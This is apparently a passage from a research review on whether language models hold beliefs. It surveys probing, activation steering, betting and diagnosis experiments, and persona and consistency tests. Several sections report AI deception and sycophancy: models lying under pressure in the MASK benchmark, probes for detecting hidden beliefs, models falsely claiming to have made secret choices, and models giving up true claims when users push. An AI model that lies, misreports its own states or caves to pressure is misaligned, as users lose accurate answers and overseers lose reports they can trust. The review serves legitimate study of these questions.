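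The researchers then replayed two conversations from other sources as if Gemma had taken part. One is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the power of chakras (energy centres in some spiritual traditions) and ends by calling itself a god. In both, the margin on basic science questions stayed positive, but the margin on questions about the conversation's topic became negative. The accuracy of the model's answers followed the same pattern.

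| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The result on chakras is the more convincing, because philosophers dispute some of the answers about machine consciousness that the scoring treats as correct.

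On these topics the activations and the answers changed together, so the probe did not reveal a sensible belief behind the strange answers. When the researchers added an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies, the margin moved much of the way back. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role rather than changing its beliefs.

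They tried only a few conversations, and the smallest Gemma 3 model they tested, with 4 billion parameters, hardly changed. But personas cause problems for other probes too. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and tested eight existing probes on 8,916 of the responses. Many of the probes failed, particularly when they had to separate right answers from wrong ones given by the same character. This test is fairer because a probe tested across different characters can succeed by detecting which one the model is playing.

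### Why readable information may not be used

A probe may detect whether a sentence is true from activations that don't influence the model's answer. Similarly, a doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, but the child doesn't rely on those bones to know his age.

Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. By reversing the uncle's predictions, the nephew can forecast prices accurately. His forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle invests according to his own predictions. Levinstein and Herrmann borrow three conditions for representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activations represents a property, such as truth, only if the pattern carries information about that property, the model uses that information, and the pattern could misrepresent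 the property. A probe's accuracy on new sentences is evidence only that the first condition is met.

To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers change the activations and see whether the answers change. If u is the direction, scaled to length 1, they can

- push the activations along it, replacing h with h + αu, where α sets how hard they push
- remove it, replacing h with h − (h·u)u
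- swap the amount of u between two prompts, such as a true statement and a false one.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) changed a model's activations so that it treated false statements as true and true ones as false. This is much better evidence that those activations play a role in the model's processing than a probe's accuracy could be. Later results are mixed. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes truth directions that work only in one domain from general ones. In a small Llama model, pushing activations along most of the domain-specific directions favoured right answers by making wrong ones less probable, but pushing along the general direction made the model do worse.

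*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a model that always answered falsely in episodes involving a "rival". A probe could decode the truth from the model's activations perfectly. But pushing the activations along the truth direction, at any strength tested, produced no truthful answers in 1,000 episodes, so the underlying rate of truthful answers was very unlikely to be above 0.3%. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined the probe from *Truth is Universal* and found that the activation features closest to the probe's direction need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour.

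Interventions can mislead too. If the answer doesn't change, the model may store the same information elsewhere, or the researchers may have intervened at the wrong point in the network. If it does change, the intervention may have created activations that never occur in normal use, or just made the model more likely to say "yes". Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing Gemma's activations in one direction made it more likely to answer yes to questions about chakras when there was no earlier conversation, but more likely to answer no after the chakras conversation. A convincing experiment would include statements for which the right answer is no, test the intervention in several contexts, and check whether related answers changed as well.

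### A slip, a misreading or no settled belief

When a probe and an answer disagree, one interpretation is that the probe shows what the model believes and the answer is a slip or a lie. The Pluto sentence looks like a slip. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) uses yes-or-no questions about whether one thing causes another. It compares each answer with a probe's reading from the same run of the model, so neither chance nor a change of wording can explain a mismatch. The paper concludes that models can encode the direction of causation without expressing it in their answers.

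Calling a model's answer a lie requires evidence that the model believes the opposite, and a mismatch between its internal states and its answer isn't enough. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs, which showed up in their written reasoning and carried over to new tasks. All four detectors had worked better on more capable models when the models were prompted to lie. On the 13 trained models, the three detectors that used activations or token probabilities did much worse. The fourth, a separate language model that read the written reasoning, was right about 82% of the time, partly because Cooney had selected for beliefs that were visible there. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

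The answer may also show the model's belief, while the probe has found something else. An atheist who studied theology can tell which statements the Catholic Church teaches. With detailed enough recordings of his brain activity, a probe trained on Church teaching might classify those statements almost perfectly, but that wouldn't show that he believes them. Keeping track of what people believe would be similarly useful to a model trained on human text. The failures on negated sentences show that a probe can fit its training sentences very well while tracking the wrong thing.

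Often, though, neither the probe nor the answer deserves priority. Across several models and datasets, probes and answers disagree mostly where at least one of them is uncertain. If a probe gives a claim 0.55 and the model's probability of answering yes is 0.45, they fall on opposite sides of the 0.5 cut-off, but neither indicates a firm belief. Gemma's answers about who makes the Volvo B58 are more confident, but they conflict. It usually writes "BMW", but when asked to check, it gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same 98% chance of being right. The probe's score is higher for "Volvo Buses", but still below 0.5. Gemma has some information that points to the right answer, Volvo Buses, but it would be wrong to say that it believes this answer, or that it clearly believes BMW makes the B58.

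### What behaviour adds to internal evidence

Goldstein and Levinstein hoped that complete access to a model's internal states would make it easier to identify its beliefs. Friedman and Duede reply that researchers can't interpret those states without studying how the model behaves in many situations.

Their main example is the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between belief and acceptance. To accept something is to treat it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. A barrister preparing a defence may accept that her client is innocent, and this will guide her reasoning and fit with her other assumptions. If a probe found a state in a model that did the same, the state could be either a belief or an acceptance. One can tell them apart by changing the situation, because beliefs should respond to evidence and stay much the same when only the practical stakes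 change, while acceptances vary with the stakes. For example, the barrister might accept her client's innocence when preparing the defence but not when deciding whether to lend the client money.

Fragmented belief raises a similar problem. If each situation draws on a different part of what a model believes, a probe fitted in one situation won't reveal the rest. Friedman and Duede find it hard to see how classifier probes could discover such fragmentation. Work by Lampinen and colleagues suggests that this view is too pessimistic, since they used a probe to find internal differences between contexts. But they needed the model's behaviour to interpret these differences. They used "opposite day" to separate true answers from appropriate ones, and compared the change in the model's activations with the change in its answers.

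All three theories of belief count an internal state as a belief only if it affects what the model does. Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four criteria for belief in language models, and one is that the model uses the internal state. Information that only a researcher's probe can use therefore doesn't answer the objection that a model's answers are inconsistent.

Internal evidence is still useful, because two models can give the same wrong answer when only one of them has information that could correct it. But asking Gemma where to order spare parts for a B58 would do more to show that it believes Volvo Buses makes the bus than training a better probe would.

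## Do a model's decisions fit the beliefs it states?

Premise 1 of the sceptical argument requires a believer to use its beliefs to decide what to do. If a model outputs a 70% probability for an event but acts as though the event were unlikely, the 70% may be just text, with no bearing on anything else the model does.

Credences make the link easier to test, because a credence and a set of payoffs together determine which choice is best.

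### Bets against the model's own forecasts

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) report that models often bet against their own forecasts. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. In one prompt, they asked for the model's forecast. In another, they gave a market price and asked the model to bet some of an imaginary $100.

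If a model puts the chance of an event at 60% and the market price implies 45%, it should bet on yes, because by its own estimate yes is underpriced. Each model bet on the side favoured by its own forecast at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time.

The stronger models could bet well when the odds were clear. GPT-4o and both Gemini models placed the best possible bet every time when the question was whether a fair coin would land heads and the market probability was 25% or 75%. Models also mostly chose the same side on Metaculus questions when the researchers changed the goal of the bet, so those bets weren't random.

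The prompt may explain part of the mismatch. Pal and colleagues told the model to form a new estimate after seeing the market price. If its old estimate was close to that price, a small change could put the new one on the other side of it. Their sample prompt also contains only one worked example, a bet on yes, whereas the coin-toss prompt has one for each side. If the example biased models towards yes, their bets would be consistent with one another but still not match their forecasts.

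In a second experiment, Pal and colleagues tested whether models revise their probabilities as Bayes' rule requires. They gave a model some of a patient's measurements, read off its probability that the patient had diabetes, and then revealed the rest. Suppose the first probability is 20%, and the model rates the new measurements as three times as likely in someone with diabetes as in someone without it. The odds should rise from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a probability of 43%. On average, the models' revised probabilities differed by up to 30% from those implied by their earlier answers. For every model except GPT-4o, the revised probability also predicted the real diagnosis less accurately than the first one.

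These probabilities may not be credences. The models often refused to state a number, so Pal and colleagues asked whether the profile "would be classified as diabetic" and compared the probabilities of the one-letter answers T and F. A model that is sure the risk is 30% should answer F nearly every time, because someone with a 30% risk probably doesn't have diabetes. Its probability for T would then be close to zero even though nothing was wrong with its beliefs. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* also gives a more favourable picture, finding that among base models from five families, the larger and more capable ones revise their probabilities more consistently.

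In a third experiment, the result depended on how the researchers measured confidence. Pal and colleagues challenged models' answers with remarks such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect" and recorded whether the models stuck to them. A model whose confidence guides its behaviour should defend its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. The researchers scored this from −1 (the reverse of what it should do) to 1 (exactly what it should do). On the factual questions of SimpleQA, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.64 when they measured confidence by how often it gave the same answer in 100 attempts. It scored −0.89 when they used the probability it assigned to "T" when asked whether its answer was true. So the model defended its confident answers either more or less often than its doubtful ones, depending on which measure was right. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that poor measurement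 could explain some of the inconsistencies they found.

*Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?* (2024) had earlier compared a model's "stated answer" to a multiple-choice question with its "revealed belief", the probabilities it gave to different ways of completing a text. For example, a model's answer might be that each face of a fair die is equally likely, while its continuations of a passage about someone rolling one favour some numbers. Models did well on the multiple-choice questions, but the probabilities they gave to continuations often differed from the true ones. This is weak evidence of a conflict in belief, because dice in stories land on six more often than they should, and a novelist can write such a scene without having a false belief about dice.

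### When does a stated probability sum up what a model thinks?

A model's stated probability can be badly wrong and still guide its decisions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* sets out two conditions that a stated probability should meet if it does guide them, whatever the model's goals are.

A model's stated probability should reflect all the relevant information the model uses in its decisions. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, and in separate conversations diagnoses the disease in 40 of them. If those 40 turn out to have it more often than the other 60, the model was using information it had left out of the 30%. The model's decisions should also shift steadily in one direction as its stated probability rises.

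The paper tests GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four kinds of diagnosis. All three failed the first condition on every task, Llama by much more than the others. Knowing the model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 15% for Llama, and by 5% to 6% for the other two. Only one of the 16 combinations of model and task clearly violated the second condition (GPT-5 is counted twice, with high and minimal reasoning). Meeting both conditions would still not prove that a model holds the belief it states, because a model that was deliberately misreporting its beliefs might meet them too.

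### One number behind sixteen answers

If a stated probability is an imperfect sign of a belief, a single mismatch between what a model says and what it does doesn't show that the belief is missing. Smolin and Wilder therefore look for one hidden number behind a model's answers to many questions about the same case.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. One patient was a 70-year-old man who reported no high blood pressure, diabetes or cardiovascular disease. The second domain was Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. The model read the transcript of a game up to some point and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, the model predicted which of two versions of a survey experiment would produce the higher average response.

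Each case came with 16 questions, asked separately. Three were about probability. The model had to give a number, pick a range and choose a description from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these left the stakes open, and the remaining 12 formed four matched triplets, each of which put the same choice in three ways. In one triplet, the model had to decide

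- whether to screen the patient, if screening is right whenever the chance of disease is at least 33.3%
- whether to screen the patient, if missing a case is twice as costly as screening a healthy person
- whether to accept a bet that wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not.

Let z be the model's credence that the patient has the disease. Not screening has an expected loss of 2z, and screening has an expected loss of 1 − z. Screening has the lower expected loss when 2z is greater than 1 − z, or when z is above 1/3. The bet has an expected gain of 2z − (1 − z), or 3z − 1, which is also positive when z is above 1/3, so the two choices are equivalent. The table gives the results for two credences.

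| Credence | Expected cost of not screening | Expected cost of screening | Expected gain from the bet | Right answer to all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.25 | no |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | yes |

The other triplets used thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%, with matching costs and bets.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that a model's chance of answering yes to a decision question rises with its hidden credence, according to this equation:

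logit Pr(yes to question j) = α_j + β_j · logit(z)

The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. It is zero at 50%, negative below that and positive above. The number β_j sets how sharply the decision depends on the credence, and it must be positive so that a higher credence always makes yes more likely. The numbers α_j and β_j together determine the tipping point, the credence at which the model is equally likely to answer yes or no.

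Suppose α is 2.77 and β is 4 for one question, which puts the tipping point at 1/3. A model with a credence of 25% would then say yes about 16% of the time, and a model with a credence of 40% would say yes about 76% of the time. With a larger β, the answers would switch more abruptly from no to yes as credence rises. When the model is asked for a numerical probability, Smolin and Wilder assumed that its answers scatter around z itself, which puts z on the ordinary scale of probability.

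They estimated α and β for each question from most of the cases, holding out a fifth. For each held-out case, they inferred z from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about probability.

The restrictions in the equation matter because a single number can encode any pattern of answers if the rule for decoding it is complicated enough. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, makes the general point that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs, and that sufficiently strange beliefs and preferences could explain any behaviour. The number counts as a credence only if it affects decisions roughly as a credence would in a rational agent.

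### How well did the number predict?

The predictions were good for highly capable models. Smolin and Wilder's main measure was the concordance index. Among pairs of patients where the model would screen one and not the other, the index is the share in which the predictions gave the screened patient the higher chance of being screened. Guessing would score 0.5, and the predictions for capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. They also accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in these models' answers (R-squared, which would be zero for a prediction that always gave the average answer).

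Less capable models scored much lower on both measures. Their decisions tended to follow the inferred credence, but weakly and noisily, while strong models' decisions came closer to switching at a fixed point. The nine models ranged from Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The comparison is a little rough because Smolin and Wilder dropped any case where a model didn't give all 16 answers in a readable form. This removed 37% of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf cases but almost none of the GPT-5.6 models' cases.

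Smolin and Wilder tested whether their method had only learned each model's habits for each question. They estimated the relation between credence and decision from two of the three wordings and used it to predict answers to the third. They also estimated it from two of the domains and predicted decisions in the other. The most capable models' decisions remained highly predictable, with R-squared between about 0.6 and 0.8 even when both the wording and the domain were new. Accuracy dropped significantly for the less capable models.

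They also tried giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, which made almost no difference. If a model had one estimate of a patient's risk for betting and another for medical advice, a second number should have improved the predictions. So in these domains, the answers seem to come from one estimate.

The probability that a capable model states is also a good guide to this estimate. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Pal and colleagues found a much looser fit between what models say and what they decide. Newer models may explain part of the difference, and so may the method. Smolin and Wilder checked whether decisions followed the stated probabilities, while Pal and colleagues checked whether decisions matched them exactly.

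### Contradictory answers from a single estimate

The same behaviour can pass the first kind of test and fail the second. Suppose a model's credence that a patient has kidney disease is 40%. It says yes when told to screen anyone whose risk is at least 33.3%. But it turns down a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1, because it accepts such bets only when its credence is at least 50%. Taken literally, the first answer implies a credence of at least 33.3% and the second a credence below that. Yet the model would say yes to both questions about a patient at 60% and no to both about a patient at 20%. A single credence for each patient predicts all these answers, as long as we know that the model is more reluctant to bet than to screen.

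Smolin and Wilder estimated each model's tipping point for every wording and compared it with the one the prompt specified. The weaker models' tipping points were often far from the correct value and varied systematically with the wording. Many models needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described differently. These framing effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model tested, and its tipping points were the closest to the values its prompts specified.

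Smolin and Wilder point out that reluctance to bet isn't always a mistake, because someone who dislikes risk may reasonably turn down a favourable bet. Some people who think their team will probably win still don't bet on it.

However, because each question gets its own tipping point, a model can fit the equation while departing far from its instructions. A model told to screen patients at 5% would still fit if it reliably screened them only at 90%. We could conclude that it considered some patients more likely to be ill than others, but its decisions would give us little reason to say that its credence for a particular patient was 40%. Smolin and Wilder accept something close to this, suggesting that weaker models have degrees of belief but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities.

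A weaker model could also contradict itself because its probability estimate changes with the stakes. No fixed credence would then explain its answers. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) separated this failure from a poor choice of action. They tested six Gemma and Qwen models with at most 12 billion parameters on 200 cases from 20 domains. In one case, a 27-year-old student has failed every course so far, and the model must decide whether to offer academic support. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to help a student who drops out costs 1,000. Support is therefore worthwhile if the student's chance of dropping out is at least 100/(100 + 1,000), or about 9.1%.

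Yamin and colleagues first asked models for the probability that a student would drop out, without mentioning costs, and averaged five answers. In a new conversation, they described the costs and asked for both a probability and a decision. The small models' probabilities shifted after the researchers described the costs. Apart from random variation, the probabilities should have stayed the same, because the price of academic support is no evidence about whether a student will drop out. The small models also chose actions that didn't follow from the probabilities they had just stated. For example, a model might put the risk at 30% and withhold support, even though the costs made support the better choice at that risk.

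Training reduced both failures, including in domains and payoff descriptions left out of the training. The training examples used each model's own earlier probabilities and never the true outcomes, so the models were learning to apply their estimates rather than improve them. This suggests that the untrained models made some of their bad decisions because they lacked the skill to apply their estimates. Lack of this skill is a weaker explanation for the shifting probabilities. The training also taught the models to keep their probabilities fixed, so their later stability doesn't show that they had stable estimates before.

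### Consistency checks in a test of lying

A model may also contradict its belief because it is lying. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used consistency to establish what a model believed before testing its honesty. They asked each model about a fact three times in neutral circumstances. If the question had a yes-or-no answer, they added two indirect questions about related details. They credited the model with a belief only if all the answers agreed, and otherwise recorded "no belief".

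Larger models passed these checks more often, which is further evidence that inconsistency declines as models improve. The checks concerned facts that models learned in training, whereas Smolin and Wilder put most of the evidence in the prompt. But Ren and colleagues also recorded "no belief" when a model didn't know the answer, so larger models may have passed more often partly because they knew more, not because they used their knowledge more consistently.

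After establishing what the models believed, Ren and colleagues put them in situations that rewarded a false statement. GPT-4o contradicted its earlier answers in 44.5% of the examples. When they later removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its answers matched their classification 83.6% of the time. Anyone who counts all these contradictions as evidence against belief has to explain why the model could usually identify them as false statements afterwards.

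### What prediction leaves open

Smolin and Wilder's evidence for belief is entirely predictive, which is the right kind for an interpretationist. But a representationalist will want to know whether anything in the model corresponds to z.

Another possible explanation is that old age and high blood pressure push each of the 16 answers towards yes separately, without the model ever combining them into an estimate. The answers would still rise and fall together, and a single number would predict them, but that number would summarise the patient's condition rather than an estimate made by the model. This can't be the whole explanation, because Smolin and Wilder also found that answers usually fit together better when they followed the same stretch of the model's reasoning than when they followed different reasoning about the same case.

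Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested whether models' confidence affects their decisions in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). They gave four models 1,000 difficult questions with four options each and measured the models' confidence in their answers. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, declining to answer. Low confidence in the first round was by far the best predictor of declining in the second. They also changed the internal state of one model, Gemma 3 27B, by pushing its activations along the direction from their average on low-confidence questions to their average on high-confidence ones. This made the model decline less often, and pushing the other way made it decline more often.

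The experiment is good evidence that something in those activations affects the decision, but it may not be purely confidence. Kumaran and colleagues selected the high-confidence questions by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for declining. The direction they found could therefore include a tendency to decline, and pushing against that tendency would make the model answer more often regardless of its confidence. They attribute most of the effect to a shift of probability between declining and the real answers, which doesn't fully separate confidence from a tendency to decline.

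Kumaran and colleagues also asked each model, in a separate step, to rate its confidence in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In all four models, these ratings helped predict when the model would decline to answer, even after the researchers accounted for its token probabilities. The ratings were worse than the token probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, so they can't have helped just because they tracked which questions the model would get right.

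Both studies used isolated decisions. Smolin and Wilder note that theirs covers only single choices about matters with two possible outcomes. All 16 questions about a patient concern whether he has kidney disease, and none tests whether the model would use that belief to infer something else, such as which drugs might harm him. A longer task requires a model to keep its beliefs up to date as well as act on them, and *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models get worse at this as a game goes on. In the early rounds, the beliefs researchers read from a model's internal states followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the beliefs it stated, but both drifted from it in later rounds. A model could therefore do well on all 16 questions about a Werewolf transcript and still lose track of its beliefs about the same player during a game.

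## Do conflicting answers in different conversations come from one believer?

Two conflicting answers count as evidence against belief only if the same believer gave both. If one witness says a car was red and another says it was blue, neither has contradicted himself. Gemini was asked about the river and the salt flat in separate conversations, and many of the tests of rewording, negation and probability also used a new conversation for each question. Someone who thinks models have beliefs can therefore reply that each answer came from a different believer.

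### The weights, the instance or the character

The simplest candidate for the believer is the model, the set of weights used in every conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports three objections to this from the philosopher David Chalmers: a model is an abstract object, like a mathematical function; it doesn't change during a conversation; and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs predicts what it will do. The hardware is a worse candidate, because one conversation may use a server in New York for one reply and one in Texas for the next, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once.

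In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to virtual entities, each tied to the thread of one conversation. He says they have "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether these are beliefs in the full sense. Beckmann and Butlin prefer to say that we talk to an instance, meaning one model running on one conversation. The two views differ when a service switches models partway through a conversation, for example to send a hard question to a reasoning model, because the same thread then continues with a new instance.

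Beckmann and Butlin favour the instance because it carries forward more than the text. As a model works through a conversation, it stores activations for each token, and later steps draw on them. When Claude had to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before the next line began, and the line ended with that word. If another model had taken over after the words "His hunger", it would have had the text without the plan, and might have ended the line with "habit".

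The believer could also be a character that the model plays. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a base model as a simulator that can continue a text in the voice of almost anyone. In their view, the simulator has no beliefs of its own, although a character can appear to have them. They imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. If it says that France are the champions, it is playing someone well informed as of 2018.

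Their paper focuses on base models, but developers now train assistants towards one character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that posttraining brings out and refines a particular Assistant. This makes a character a better candidate for the believer, because the same one appears in many conversations. Beckmann and Butlin think the believer could be either a separate Assistant in each conversation or a single Assistant that takes part in all of them.

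| The believer is | Two answers in separate conversations come from | Two answers in one conversation come from |
|---|---|---|
| the model | one believer | one believer |
| the instance | two believers | one believer, unless the model changes |
| the thread | two believers | one believer |
| a character in one conversation | two believers | one believer, unless the character changes |
| a character across conversations | one believer, if the character is the same | one believer, unless the character changes |

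Beckmann and Butlin don't choose between the instance and the two kinds of character. The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all these candidates because he thinks too little connects one step of the model's processing to the next for any believer to last through a conversation. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) defend characters against this view, which they call illusionism.

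### One case, five lines of reasoning

Two instances of one model can read the same evidence and reach different conclusions, because sampling leads their reasoning in different directions. Smolin and Wilder measured the size of this effect in Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, using 30 cases from each of their three domains.

1. They asked the model to reason about the question, such as how likely a player was to be the werewolf, without requiring a number.
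2. They did this five times, which gave five different pieces of reasoning.
3. They continued each piece five times, asking separately each time for a probability.

All 25 answers about a case came from the same weights and evidence, but only answers within the same group of five shared the same reasoning. Smolin and Wilder found that differences in reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variance among the 25 answers.

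Suppose one piece of reasoning leads to answers of 20% and 40%, and another leads to answers of 40% and 60%. The two averages, 30% and 50%, are each 10 points from the overall average of 40%, and each answer is also 10 points from the average for its own piece of reasoning. The reasoning therefore accounts for half the variance, and the later sampling accounts for the other half. The split would be the same if every gap were a tenth as large, so it doesn't measure how far apart the instances' estimates were.

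Answers that followed one piece of reasoning could usually still predict answers that followed another, though generally less well than answers that shared the same reasoning. Smolin and Wilder conclude that instances of one model tend to have similar beliefs, but that it is sometimes useful to distinguish them. They don't claim to have settled whether the believer is the model or each instance, and it is hard to see how this experiment could, since one believer can also give different answers. A doctor who reads the same notes on two mornings may put a patient's risk at 30% on the first and 50% on the second.

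A new conversation may make no difference for facts stored in the weights. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) collected 81 trivia questions that Qwen 2.5 7B got wrong both at first and when asked to answer again. Starting a new chat corrected none of the answers. This is a weak test of stability, since an identical question is likely to get the same answer in a new chat. But it suggests that these mistakes come from the model rather than from a particular conversation.

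### A secret target that changes

Within one conversation it is harder to blame a conflict on two believers, because the weights and the instance usually stay the same.

Shanahan and colleagues proposed a thought experiment based on the game of twenty questions. They predicted that a model asked to think of an object would give answers consistent with its earlier ones without ever picking an object, whereas a person would pick one and stick to it. If the player gave up and asked for the object, then regenerated the reply, the model would sometimes name a different object that fitted the earlier answers just as well.

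Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, turned this into an experiment. They gave a model ten numbers, or ten things such as a panda and the Eiffel Tower, and told it to choose one secretly. A second model asked yes-or-no questions to find out which. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation so far and, in the copy, asked the first model which item it had chosen. The original game continued without that question. The table shows how often the named item changed from one turn to the next.

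| Model | Numbers | Numbers, with reasoning | Things | Things, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | not tested | 23% | not tested |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 29% | 11% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 38% | 54% | 38% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 71% | 12% | 33% |

The item changed at least once in nearly every game. The researchers set the temperature to zero for the versions without reasoning, so random sampling explains little of this. GPT-4o's yes-or-no answers never contradicted one another, according to the model used to judge them, so a player could not have noticed the changes.

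This is poor evidence that models lack beliefs about the world. The models probably never chose an item, so they had no belief about the choice to lose. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) describes a model that admitted, when challenged, that it had written no secret word down and had been checking each letter against any word that would fit. A model's earlier claim to have a word in mind would then be false in the way that people are sometimes wrong about themselves. *The Artificial Self* likewise notes that models readily claim to have made hidden choices when they have made none.

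An easy remedy is to put the chosen item in the model's context. When Luo and colleagues did this, the item stopped changing. Shanahan and colleagues had suggested letting the model record its choice in a hidden monologue. Training was less effective. When Luo and colleagues penalised a Qwen model for departing from its first choice, the share of turns in which the item changed fell from 37% to 14%, but the item still changed at least once in 95% of games.

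The game seems to support Birch, since a choice that wasn't in the text didn't last. But Beckmann and Butlin report a small experiment in which a model's answers depended on more than the text. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which its character had drifted from the usual assistant to a supposedly conscious being. They then altered the activations it had stored for its own earlier replies, without changing the text. The model had called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times they asked who it was, but after the change it called itself a language model all ten times. So an instance can carry a character forward in its activations, even if it doesn't usually carry a secret number.

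### Giving up "2 + 2 = 4"

We have more reason to think a model believes a claim if it sticks to that claim under pressure, especially when much else depends on the claim. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) call a belief core if giving it up would force a person to revise many others. They tested models on five claims: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth isn't flat, that evolution is true, that the Apollo landings happened and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They acknowledge that the claim about Madrid is the least central.

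Each dialogue began with the model rejecting the false version of the claim. The user then pressed it without offering evidence about the claim itself. Some of the pressure was social, such as appeals to trust, and some was philosophical, such as general doubts about whether a model can know anything. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgement, but not if it admitted uncertainty while still affirming the truth.

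In the first round, in October 2025, all eight models eventually gave way, typically after three to eight turns. In February 2026, the researchers tested eight successors. Some, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted social pressure that had worked on the older models and gave way only after longer philosophical argument.

These results show that models can abandon a claim, but not how often they do. Sokol and colleagues ran each dialogue five times and counted a claim as lost if the model abandoned it even once. A model with a 20% chance of abandoning a claim in each run would be counted as losing it 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). They also didn't report how often models endorsed the falsehood rather than only suspending judgement, and they tested no people for comparison. They accept that a model might have been going along with the user, although they told it not to pretend and excluded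 answers that it marked as hypothetical. They conclude that models don't always protect these five claims, which is much weaker than saying that models have no core beliefs.

Suspending judgement about arithmetic needn't be inconsistent. A philosophy student may decide in a seminar that nobody knows anything, including that 2 + 2 = 4, and still use arithmetic to check her change. It would be more worrying if a model that had given up the claim that 2 + 2 = 4 started getting ordinary sums wrong, but Sokol and colleagues didn't test this. GPT-4o did build on the claim that the Earth is flat, explaining day and night by a sun that circles overhead. Someone who believed the claim would do this, but so would a novelist writing a story set on a flat Earth.

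Someone who can't answer a sceptical argument can still keep their belief and conclude that the argument must be wrong somewhere. The most damaging finding, reported by Sokol and colleagues, is that no model did this at the point where it gave way. The models kept a claim until they ran out of replies and then dropped it, as people might do with a claim they regarded as open to debate.

### Do models defend confident answers more?

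*Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes that, on average, a model shouldn't defer to the user more often when its confidence is higher. Both stubborn and deferential models can meet this standard.

Whether models meet the standard depends on how researchers measure confidence, as Pal and colleagues found. Tran compared four measures in the same conversations and found that they didn't change together. As the user kept talking, Qwen 2.5 7B's stated confidence fell even when its accuracy didn't, while the probability of the words in its answer often rose. Tran concludes that the four measures can't all be estimates of one underlying confidence. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that reasoning models' confidence under repeated challenge was almost unrelated to whether they were right, with a correlation of 0.07.

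Tran also tested rejecting an answer and suggesting another separately, though users often do both together. Asking again, up to the fifth turn, corrected only two of the 81 persistent errors. Supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95% of them, depending on the phrasing. Supplying a plausible wrong answer turned many of the model's right answers into wrong ones. The suggested answer therefore mattered much more than the disagreement, although just telling the model that it was wrong could also make it change a right answer.

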